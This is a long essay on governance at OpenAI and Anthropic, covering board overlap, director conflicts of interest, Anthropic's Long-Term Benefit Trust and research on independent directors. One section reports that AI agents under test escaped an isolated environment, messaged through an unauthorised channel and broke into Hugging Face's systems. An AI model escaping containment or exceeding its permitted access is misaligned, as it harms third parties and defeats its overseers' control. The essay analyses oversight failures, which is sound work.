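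Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He had been asked whether the Foundation had staff for safety research, and a charity can oversee research without doing any. But the description is still odd, because a Foundation committee can stop the company from releasing a model.

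The company may be lending the committee employees without announcing it. If it isn't, the Foundation's directors can't easily blame the company, because under the California agreement the Foundation's board decides when the two disagree about how much support the Foundation reasonably needs. If the committee has no staff, it has either not asked for any or not persuaded the Foundation's board to insist.

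### Nine people on both boards

At the time of the restructuring, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince later joined both boards, bringing the overlap to nine of the Foundation's ten directors. Christiano then joined only the Foundation's board, making it nine of eleven.

OpenAI says this arrangement avoids "fragmented governance". Its *Built to benefit everyone* calls the result the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry. OpenAI has a reasonable case for some overlap, because a director who attends the company's meetings can hear about a plan early and object before the company spends much money on it.

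But nine shared directors is a lot. The Danish companies that Hansmann and Thomsen studied did best when they shared only one or two directors with their foundation.

The overlap also makes it hard for the Foundation to bargain with the company. Suppose the Foundation wants 50 of the company's engineers to check its safety tests. Taylor, as a director of the charity, should ask for as many as the mission requires, but as a director of the company he may also have to consider what shareholders would lose if those engineers stopped building products. He and eight colleagues would be on both sides of the negotiation. OpenAI must train these directors every year on the duties they owe to each organisation, but Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious people could consistently keep the two roles apart.

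### Which directors do business with OpenAI?

In its September review, Not For Private Gain found that six of the Foundation's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The other four were Kolter, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Christiano had not yet joined.

| Director | Commercial tie |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences |
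| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, reports that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after its deal with California, and that Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all personally owned shares in Cerebras. Altman also had a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion while OpenAI was discussing buying power from it. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*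 that a coalition of OpenAI's critics asked Bonta to investigate the Cerebras contract.

The contract may still have been a good one, since OpenAI needs enormous numbers of chips and few companies can supply them. Outsiders would want to know whether Altman and D'Angelo took part in the decision, but OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

Altman is an employee, so he does not count as independent. The other five directors can all meet the definition in the California agreement. Under that definition, a director cannot be an employee or manager and must have, "in the determination of the PBC Board", no relationship or interest that could compromise the director's judgment. The PBC Board is the company's board, and all five sit on it, so the board decides whether its own members qualify. The agreement does not limit how much business a director's company may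 do with OpenAI.

Stock-exchange rules do have such limits, but they don't apply to OpenAI because it is not listed. Whether the five would pass depends largely on private figures. Under the New York exchange's 2% limit, a bank as large as BNY could spend a lot on AI without disqualifying Vince, while a young company that builds its product on OpenAI's models might reach the limit sooner. D'Angelo's Cerebras shares would not automatically disqualify him, because the exchange's fixed limits cover jobs and payments, not investments in a supplier. A Delaware judge might well find that D'Angelo had a conflict over the Cerebras contract but was independent when the board discussed the safety of a new model.

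OpenAI's board has nine members, so it needs five independent directors to keep its promise of an independent majority. If it counts everyone except Altman as independent, it has eight. It could disqualify at most three of the five directors with ties without breaking that promise.

These ties probably differ a lot in importance. BNY would survive without OpenAI, and Vince is very unlikely to approve a dangerous model to get his bank a better chatbot. Sierra's products depend on the quality of the models it can buy, so Taylor has a stronger interest in OpenAI releasing better ones quickly. Cerebras's shareholders gain when OpenAI buys more computing power, so D'Angelo can profit from OpenAI's growth without owning any of its shares. A rule against owning OpenAI stock would not cover this. It is fair to say that most of OpenAI's directors would gain something, directly or through their employers,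 if the company grew faster. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation went too far, though, when she saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in the restructuring, according to LAist.

The Foundation would gain too. Besides its shares, it holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. Ignoring any new shares, the company would then be worth over $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when the public would benefit from caution. The SSC must ignore money when it makes safety decisions, but its members know that a richer Foundation could pay for more medical research, and they could sincerely regard that as part of the mission.

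### What did the committee know before the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

The company had missed several warnings, which Not For Private Gain pieced together from press reports and OpenAI's own disclosures. The agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since May. In late June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times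 report that two employees had complained to top executives months earlier about poor monitoring. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about any of this before the attack. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, has sections on the test environment, the attack, the company's response and its plans to prevent another attack, but none on the committee or the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the report also leaves out the reasoning of OpenAI's employees, which would help to show who decided what.

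If managers never told the committee about the warnings, its members' independence could not have helped, because they had nothing to decide. If the committee knew and let the tests continue, its members misjudged a serious risk despite being independent of investors. The committee may also have asked for changes that managers made too slowly. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing a short timeline.

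It would be unreasonable to expect part-time directors to review every test or crashed server. The employees' complaint to top executives is different, because a safety committee should hear about disagreements between staff who think a test is unsafe and managers who want to meet a deadline.

The attack also exposed a weakness in relying on the power to halt releases. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI was using only internally, so the committee had no release to stop. The committee's authority covers both development and deployment, but all the delays Kolter described came before a release.

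The committee might also have noticed that OpenAI's safety rules were out of date. The company's Preparedness Framework sets out how it decides whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year and update it if necessary, but had not updated it since April 2025. The framework did not mention the committee's power to halt a release that met the risk thresholds, and it left the safeguards for "critical" models, the most dangerous level, to be written later.

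After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its work on its next model, Astra, and said it would update the framework. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it promised stronger security and monitoring. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

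OpenAI released Astra within days. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, the SSC had the final say. Presumably it let the release go ahead, less than two months after the attack. That may have been sensible, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards in the tests that went wrong, and it said Astra needed stronger ones for release. But the committee has not publicly explained its most important known decision, and by 10 September Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents.

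According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses these dangers, in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

### Paul Christiano and the second seat

The Foundation appointed Christiano on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before its deadline to have a second director who does not sit on the company's board. He joined the Safety and Security Committee at the same time.

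Christiano's appointment clearly meets the promise as described by the Delaware Department of Justice, that at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, would not serve on the company's board. California's stricter version required at least one "current" Foundation director, besides the chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board. In October 2025, the most natural reading was that someone already on both boards would leave the company's board, and OpenAI itself wrote that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone. Christiano, however, was new to the Foundation's board. On a looser reading, a current director is anyone on that board when the deadline arrives.

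OpenAI has probably done enough. Even *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano meets the requirement, though its critics call this the "bare minimum" and suspect that OpenAI wanted good publicity after the Hugging Face attack. But the choice between the two readings matters in practice, because adding Christiano left nine people with divided duties, whereas there would have been eight if a sitting director had left the company's board.

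His views make him a more significant addition than the numbers alone would indicate. When he joined, he wrote that there was a substantial risk of humans catastrophically and irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near future, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He thought OpenAI could lower it considerably if it rose to the challenge. The OpenAI Foundation said its governance was stronger with people who would "challenge prevailing assumptions", and he fits that description better than most candidates would.

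Christiano has one of eleven votes on the Foundation's board and no vote on the company's board. He is keeping his job as a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced AI models. To avoid a conflict of interest, he will take no part there in evaluating any company's models or in anything that concerns OpenAI. The government will therefore evaluate models without one of its leading experts.

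### Dismissals, a missing report and plans to sell shares

In October OpenAI fired three members of its safety team who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three published a letter answering the company's allegations about them, and that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. Since the SSC was responsible for overseeing the investigation, it had good reason to find out for itself why they were fired.

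OpenAI did open itself to more outside inspection in November, when it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

The same month, California sued the company and the Foundation over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Whether or not the directors knew about these cases, the number makes it harder to treat the July attack as an isolated event that no committee could have anticipated.

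OpenAI's first annual report on its mission would be an obvious place to explain this. Not For Private Gain asked the company to state in the report when the SSC had delayed models, how the committee learned about safety incidents and what staff it had. The first anniversary of the restructuring was 28 October, and by early December there was no sign of the report. OpenAI might argue that a report on its first year can reasonably appear some weeks after the year ends.

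OpenAI is also preparing to go public. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company confidentially filed its first papers in June 2026. In August, its finance chief told employees that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. The Foundation can keep its Class N shares after a listing, but in September Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights would also survive.

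Going public might not subject OpenAI to a stricter test of independence. Because the Foundation appoints every director, OpenAI could probably claim the same exemption as Anthropic from the stock exchanges' rule that most directors be independent. It would still have to keep its promise to California to have a majority of independent directors, but its board would continue to decide who counts as independent.

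## Does Anthropic's trust give directors a stronger reason to serve the mission?

Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), by contrast, has five seats for trustees, who elect most of the company's directors but don't sit on the board. An Anthropic director who neglects the mission can therefore lose her seat by the decision of people who own no shares. This gives directors a real reason to serve the mission beyond conscience and reputation, but probably a small one. The trustees are free to care about profit too, and the company has kept many of the rules that govern them private. The founders, who sold shares to the public in November 2026, also seem better placed than anyone else to overrule the trustees.

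### Why a benefit corporation was not enough

Anthropic was already a PBC when it set up the trust in 2023, so its directors could legally give up some profit for the public good. Anthropic thought this was not enough because of externalities, which are a transaction's costs and benefits to people who never agreed to it. For example, someone defrauded by a criminal using Anthropic's model has no contract with the company and can't put pressure on it by refusing to buy, as a customer can. Anthropic expected AI's externalities to be unusually large, and ordinary corporate governance to protect the public less well as those externalities grew.

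Anthropic expected the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and did not want them to interfere in everyday business. They would, for example, make sure that managers had good reason to test a model for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market. According to Popular AI, the company's prospectus states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

The LTBT is legally a purpose trust, so its trustees hold property to serve a purpose rather than named people. The property is a single Class T share, which carries the right to elect directors. The purpose is to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances its mission with the interests of shareholders and of the people its conduct affects. Fried and Reiter point out that the trustees therefore never have to ignore investors and could always put them first. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast,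 must consider only the mission.

The trustees also have few powers besides choosing directors. Fried and Reiter found that the charter entitled the trustees to five days' notice of certain major transactions, whereas the OpenAI Foundation can veto such deals. According to loops, the trustees must also be told in advance if Anthropic plans to transfer a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. Five days may be long enough for the trustees to call the directors and object, but the directors would have to stop the deal.

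### How the trust won and lost its majority

The trust's right to elect directors grew in stages. At first it could elect one of five. It would get a second seat in May 2026 or when Anthropic had raised $5 billion, whichever came first, and a third in May 2027 or at $6 billion. Anthropic raised the money well before those dates. The board later grew to seven members, of whom the trust could elect four. Anthropic wanted to start slowly so that it could correct mistakes, and because it thought young companies work best with simple governance.

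The trustees were slow to use these rights. They had elected Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings by January 2026, but Anthropic did not announce that the trust's directors made up a majority until the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan in April. Kreps resigned in May, so the majority lasted less than seven weeks. By loops's count, this left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the seat was still empty in early October. Under the charter, the chief executive breaks ties, so for more than four months Dario Amodei could have decided any evenly split vote unless he had a conflict of interest.

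There is also some doubt about which directors the trustees elected. When Anthropic announced that Chris Liddell was joining the board, it did not say who had chosen him. Loops concluded by elimination that the trust had chosen him. Fried and Reiter, writing in the spring, listed him as the ordinary shareholders' choice and counted Daniela Amodei, the company's president, among the trust's four directors.

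| Director | Background | Elected by |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps (left in May 2026) | Co-founder of the software company Confluent | The trust |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and White House official | The trust (loops) or shareholders (Fried and Reiter) |
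| Daniela Amodei | Co-founder and president | Shareholders (loops) or the trust (Fried and Reiter) |
| Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive | Shareholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Venture capitalist at Spark Capital | Investors, before the offering |

If Fried and Reiter were right, the trust's first majority depended on one of the founders. The trustees may have had good reasons to elect her, but her vote would not have been much of a check on the company's managers.

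Even four votes out of seven might not have been enough on some issues. Under the charter that Fried and Reiter read, certain matters could require approval from either the investors' director or 61% of the board, and four of seven is only 57%. An unpublished agreement with investors listed those matters. Loops found that the version of the charter Anthropic adopted in September no longer included this rule, though the private agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

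### Who becomes a trustee

The first five trustees were Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action, Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, Zach Robinson of the charity group Effective Ventures US, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Of these, only Shah, who chairs the trust, remains. Matheny and Christiano had already left when Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms. That left three trustees, Shah and two who joined later.

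The newer trustees mostly come from government and universities. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Anthropic presented his appointment as a response to AI's growing importance for national security. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined in January 2026, Ben Bernanke in July, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, in October. One seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus that month.

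In that prospectus, Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise. But none of the four current trustees built a career in that field, and of the directors in the table whom the trust may have elected, only Daniela Amodei did. The trustees have favoured people who have run large institutions or advised governments. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the LTBT looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

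### Are the trustees independent of the company?

The trustees are financially independent, but their independence from Anthropic's managers is less clear. They serve one-year terms and consult the company about their successors, which gives managers a chance to object to a candidate who might cause trouble. It is not publicly known whether managers have ever done so.

The prospect of a job at Anthropic could also make trustees less independent. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that Cuéllar left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He had been a trustee for about seven months. Anthropic may simply have wanted to hire an experienced lawyer and diplomat it had come to know, and there is no evidence that the possibility of a job influenced anything he did as a trustee. But future trustees now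 know that the company may offer them a senior job, which gives an ambitious one some reason not to antagonise its managers. Requiring trustees to wait two years before working for Anthropic would mostly solve this.

Stubbs had a weaker tie to Anthropic. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026), he had helped Harvard secure access to Claude and other models for its staff and students. He left his Harvard advisory role less than three weeks before Anthropic announced his appointment. This tie seems unlikely to make him lenient, since Harvard doesn't need Anthropic to take risks.

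### Are the directors independent too?

Directors elected by independent trustees are not automatically independent. Anthropic mentioned no ban on owning shares when it appointed Liddell and Narasimhan, and the founders on the board do own shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven founders holds about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that. A founder who kept the pledge would still gain about $400 million if the share price rose by 10%.

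Managers also help run the board, which Daniela Amodei chairs. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic used its exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put her on the nominations and corporate governance committee, which would otherwise have only independent members. Hastings is the lead independent director, and Liddell and Narasimhan make up a new committee on safety and risk.

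So the trust's main contribution is the threat of removal. Fried and Reiter think the trustees can apparently dismiss the directors they elected at any time and for any reason, unless the unpublished trust agreement restricts this. To see how much the threat might matter, the earlier inequality for a director's vote needs one more term. She opposes a harmful release if

m × L + r × v > c + s × B

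Here r is the chance that the trustees will remove her for approving the release, and v is what her seat is worth to her. As before, m × L is her concern about the harm to the public, c is what she would personally lose by objecting, and s × B is her share of the profit.

The threat of removal works much better on directors who have no stake in the company. In the earlier example, the independent director who believed the company's assurances approved the release, because her concern was worth only $0.5 million to her and objecting would have cost her $1 million. If her seat is worth $2 million to her, she will now object when r is above 25%. If she also owns 0.01% of the company and the release would earn it $10 billion, her share of the profit is $1 million, and r would have to be above 75% to change her vote.

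Nobody knows what r is at Anthropic, but it is probably low for most decisions. The trustees would have to learn about the release, conclude that it was harmful, and dismiss someone they had chosen. Much of what they know presumably comes from the company. They could also dismiss a director they considered too cautious.

Anthropic's trust partly addresses Fried and Reiter's complaint that mission guardians are agents without principals. Anthropic's directors do have principals, the trustees, who can replace them. But the trustees also need a reason to serve the mission, and Anthropic relies on their character for that, as OpenAI does with the Foundation's directors.

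### A kill switch or a failsafe?

A large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a failsafe. In 2023, it described the trust as an experiment it was not yet ready to recommend to others, and argued that people rarely get such a design right on the first attempt. The majority needed would rise as the trust gained power, because the company would have more experience by then and the stakes would be higher.

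Fried and Reiter call the same provision a "kill switch". They think it protects investors and weakens the trust, since trustees who know that investors can dismiss them will avoid doing anything a large majority strongly opposes. Fried told Gioino that the guardians can push in a certain direction "but they can't go too far". He thinks this limit is what makes the arrangement workable, but admits that nobody has tested it.

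Fried and Reiter do not expect investors to use the switch when humanity is really in danger, partly because investors would fear public criticism or government intervention. But investors and trustees may disagree about whether it is in danger. If the trustees' directors halted a model because of a 1% risk of disaster, investors who stood to lose hundreds of billions of dollars would find it easy to believe the true risk was nearly zero.

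AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* suggests that the trustees may have too little power, whereas investors might complain that they have too much. It points out that Anthropic has never publicly demonstrated that the trustees could do anything stockholders dislike. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing how large a majority of stockholders is needed to override the trustees. The trustees are weak if 60% is enough, but nearly as secure as OpenAI's directors if it takes 95%.

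The answer is probably in the trust agreement. Loops found nothing in the charter that lets shareholders override the trust, and inferred that the override mechanism must be in the agreement. The charter and the prospectus are public, but in early October 2026 the trust agreement, the investors' rights agreement and a voting agreement that might bind the trustees were not. Later that month, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed, although Anthropic was already seeking investors for its share offering.

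### What the share offering changed

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to give its seven founders joint control of most votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The founders own about a tenth of the company's equity, but their Class F share keeps 50.1% of the general vote however many shares the company sells. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote that share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the votes of the public's shares. Amazon and Google hold a class of stock that normally has no votes.

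Fried and Reiter wrote about the kill switch in May, when they expected an offering to dilute the founders and make it easier for other investors to remove the trustees. But if a vote to change the trust counts the founders' share in the usual way, removal is now harder for those investors, because all the other shareholders together have 49.9% and can't reach a majority without the founders. With a hypothetical threshold of two thirds, the founders would need only about a third of the remaining votes.

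Employees also received Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these shares as tie-breakers on some issues. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees side with them. On that reading, Wall Street is less of a threat to the trustees' power than Fried and Reiter thought, and the managers overseen by the trustees' directors are more of one. Many employees also own ordinary shares, so they may not be neutral in a dispute about profit.

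A founder could reasonably reply that this protects the mission. Public investors can't force the company to sack cautious trustees, and the founders started Anthropic because they took the dangers of AI seriously. But the protection depends on the founders' judgment, and the trust was supposed to help when that judgment failed.

The trustees may become more important later. The founders' share ends once fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days, but the trust's share has no expiry date. KSL reports that the board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would make a quick takeover harder. Today's trustees choose their successors, who could end up with more power than they have.

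### The February 2026 change to the promise to pause

Two decisions from February 2026 give some idea of how Anthropic behaves when following its mission would cost it money. The first concerned its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for matching safeguards to a model's dangers. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* says that the original version, from September 2023, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models became more powerful faster than the company could make them safe. Employees told one critic more than a dozen times that the policy bound them as Ulysses was bound to the mast when he sailed past the sirens.

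In February, Anthropic said it would no longer pause work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had released one that was as good or better, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fried and Reiter cite.

There is a respectable case for dropping the promise to pause. If a rival already sells an equally dangerous model, a pause by Anthropic may prevent little harm and lose the company its influence. But a company that is far ahead gives up very little by promising to pause. The promise becomes hard to keep when rivals catch up, which is when Anthropic dropped it. An outsider can't tell whether the directors honestly changed their minds about what would help humanity or drifted towards profit, because both would have led to the same vote.

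The original policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust. The trustees' February advice is not public. The trust's directors did not yet have a majority, and only three of the five trustee seats were filled, so the decision is not a fair test of the completed structure. Still, the trust did not prevent the company from weakening its best-known safety promise.

### The refusal of the Pentagon's demands

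The second decision went the other way. The US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In response, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with the government and military contractors. *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a 27 August 2026 ruling by a federal court in California that the designation was unlawful retaliation.

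Goldblatt uses this dispute to test whether corporate structure matters. In the abstract published on LexBlog, he argues that OpenAI had the most elaborate safeguards for its mission but did not visibly resist the government's demands, while Anthropic had thinner safeguards and a leader willing to risk the company's survival. He concludes that the difference was "leadership conviction, not corporate form".

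The comparison is suggestive, but it involves only two companies and one dispute. OpenAI may have resisted in private. The companies also differed in more than their leaders and structures, including their existing contracts and the opinions of their staff. Anthropic's structure may also have helped Amodei act on his convictions, since a chief executive whose investors could easily replace the board might have given in or lost his job. Nobody has published an account of what the trustees or the outside directors told him, so they may have encouraged the refusal, tolerated it or had no part in it.

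Goldblatt's conclusion also seems less reassuring given the change to the pausing policy. In the same month, the same leaders accepted a large commercial risk to keep two restrictions on how customers use Claude and loosened a promise that might have stopped them from building a more powerful model. If their convictions decide such questions, the public depends on how a few founders interpret the mission, and the trustees matter mainly if they are willing to disagree with them.

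### The statement calling Anthropic unsafe

On 18 November 2026, two days before the share offering closed, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it. The organisers also cited the February change to the pausing policy. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

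The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they are unlikely to agree on what a safe company would do. Their number is weak evidence about whether the trust works. But the prospectus gives some support to the accusation about self-improving AI. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic makes such AI the core of its business plan and claims that it will lose to its rivals without it.

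The prospectus had already made Anthropic's position on slowing down clear. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but thinks that pacing frontier model development works only if the whole industry takes part. This fits its older argument that it has to stay at the frontier to make AI safer. A trustee could accept that argument, or decide that the company had started using it to excuse almost anything. She can act on the second view by helping to elect different directors, and the trust had a vacant board seat to fill for most of 2026.

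## What should directors know, and how differently from founders should they think?

A director whose job is to check an AI company's founders needs to know enough to follow their reasoning and think differently enough to notice when it is wrong. These requirements are hard to meet together because people mostly learn how advanced AI works by building it, and they tend to absorb the builders' assumptions. Someone from another field, such as a retired diplomat, won't share those assumptions but may not understand the company's safety report.

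### Strine's case for expertise

Even Strine, the judge who refused to treat two Stanford professors as independent in the *Oracle* case, thinks reformers have neglected expertise. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), he complains that corporate governance rules have "fetishized independence over industry expertise". In 1987, 98% of the public companies in one survey had at least two directors who were not independent. By 2023, the chief executive was the only non-independent director at 65% of S&P 500 companies.

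Strine still wants most boards to have a strong group of independent directors. But a board that insists on complete independence finds it hard to recruit people who work in its industry, and companies have become reluctant to let their managers serve on other boards. Independent directors are therefore often retired. Their average age is 63, and Strine worries that many of them have little feel for new technology.

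He also thinks directors ask too few questions. New directors assume their more experienced colleagues understand a complicated proposal, while the experienced ones don't want to admit they don't understand it.

His example is the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. Enron set up separate entities that were supposed to take over the risk of its trades and pay Enron if Enron's share price fell. But it funded them almost entirely with its own shares. Suppose one of these entities promised to pay Enron $100 million if the share price halved, and owned $100 million of Enron shares. If the price halved, the entity would have only $50 million to pay with.

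According to Strine, most of Enron's directors were respectable people who apparently had no idea the company was doing this. Tung (2011), in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, notes that 11 of the 14 were independent. Strine believes they would have found the flaw if they had made managers explain, step by step, how the protection would work when the price fell.

Enron is a better argument for having directors who ask questions than for having directors with financial expertise. Once somebody has explained the arrangement in plain words, a director doesn't need experience with derivatives to see that a company can't insure itself with its own shares. A director with no background in finance might even have been more willing to ask for that explanation.

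Strine proposes remedies for both problems. He wants every director to be able to explain how the company makes money and how it uses AI to do so. Directors should also see the important systems at work. At a bank that uses AI to screen loans, for example, they should look at the process as a loan officer and as a customer would. The board should assign oversight of its industry's main risks to a specialised committee, because audit committees are already busy and their members are chosen for financial expertise. Directors should ask themselves whether they are willing and able to learn what they need to know, and some should leave if the answer is no.

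He was writing mainly about companies that use AI, but the advice is easy to apply to companies that build it. Directors of an AI developer could try an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off, or spend a day with the staff who try to make it misbehave.

Strine also suggests that directors use AI to test their own thinking, but this may not help them keep up with managers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a chief executive who sometimes faces a problem she can't solve. She can ask the board for help, but asking makes her look less able and makes the board more likely to replace her. An AI adviser lets her get help privately, so she tells the board less. Shareholders then do best to choose a friendlier board, less likely to dismiss her, because otherwise she would share even less.

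Giving directors AI too offsets only part of this effect, unless it improves their abilities significantly more than the chief executive's. That seems unlikely at an AI company, where the chief executive can use models that nobody outside the company has seen. Ferreira and Li have no data on real boards, and they assume for simplicity that directors can solve any problem the chief executive brings them. Directors at AI companies are probably less useful as technical advisers than this assumes, which gives managers even less reason to confide in them.

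### When outsiders help and when they hurt

The best evidence on what directors need to know comes from a study of ordinary companies. In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) studied rules that forced some American companies to add independent directors between 1999 and 2003. They compared the performance of these companies in 2000 and 2005 with that of companies that already complied. This avoids much of the usual problem of companies choosing boards that suit them.

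They also estimated how hard each company was for an outsider to understand. They counted the financial analysts who forecast its profits, and measured how much those analysts disagreed and how wrong they were. A company with few analysts and poor forecasts counted as hard to understand.

On average, adding independent directors made no clear difference. But the average hid two opposite effects, which Tung reports for the easiest and hardest quarters of the companies:

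| Effect of a 10% increase in the percentage of independent directors | Easiest to understand | Hardest to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Market value relative to the cost of replacing the company's assets | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual stock return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

A leading AI developer is probably one of the companies that are hard to understand. The most important facts about it, such as what an unreleased model can do, are secret and technical, and may be out of date within months. If the results carry over to AI developers, adding outsiders to their boards could make the boards' decisions worse.

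Tung gives two reasons for caution. Managers influence how well analysts can forecast, so the measure partly reflects how open a company chooses to be. More importantly, directors, unlike analysts, can demand internal documents, so they may understand a company that analysts find hard to forecast. Like the older studies of board independence, this one measured only financial performance.

Duchin and colleagues found that directors' expertise had no statistically significant effect on performance, which seems awkward for Strine. But they recorded only whether a director had financial expertise, an academic post, or a job as an executive or consultant at another company. None of these shows whether she understood what the company made. The result is a good reason not to be impressed by a distinguished CV, but it is only weak evidence that technical knowledge is useless.

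The study also suggests making information easier for outside directors to get, instead of replacing them with insiders. An AI company could do this by giving its directors more time, their own staff and direct access to the people who test its models.

### What would it take to question a release?

Ordinary boards have little time. Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo (2026), in *Board Overload*, found that the average S&P 500 board met 7.7 times in 2024, slightly less often than twenty years earlier, even though its responsibilities had grown enormously. Directors of large companies may get hundreds of pages to read before a meeting. Only 14.9% of S&P 500 companies had a technology committee. McKinsey research cited in Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) found that only 39% of the 100 largest American companies had any board-level oversight of AI, even counting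 a single director with AI expertise.

Suppose a director of an AI company receives a 200-page report concluding that a new model is safe to release. She would want to know how hard the testers tried to make the model do something dangerous, and whether they tested the version customers will use. She should ask what result would have stopped the release and whether anybody changed that threshold after seeing the results. She should also find out which employees disagreed.

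A director can ask these questions without knowing how to train a model, but she may need help judging the answers. If managers tell her that two biologists spent 30 hours trying to get the model to help with a pathogen, only somebody who has done this kind of testing will know whether 30 hours was enough.

This rough estimate of the time involved uses invented figures, but they seem modest for a decision that could affect millions of people.

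| Task for each release | Hours per director |
|---|---|
| Reading the test results and an independent summary | 10 |
| Trying the model and watching the testers | 4 |
| Talking to safety staff without their managers | 4 |
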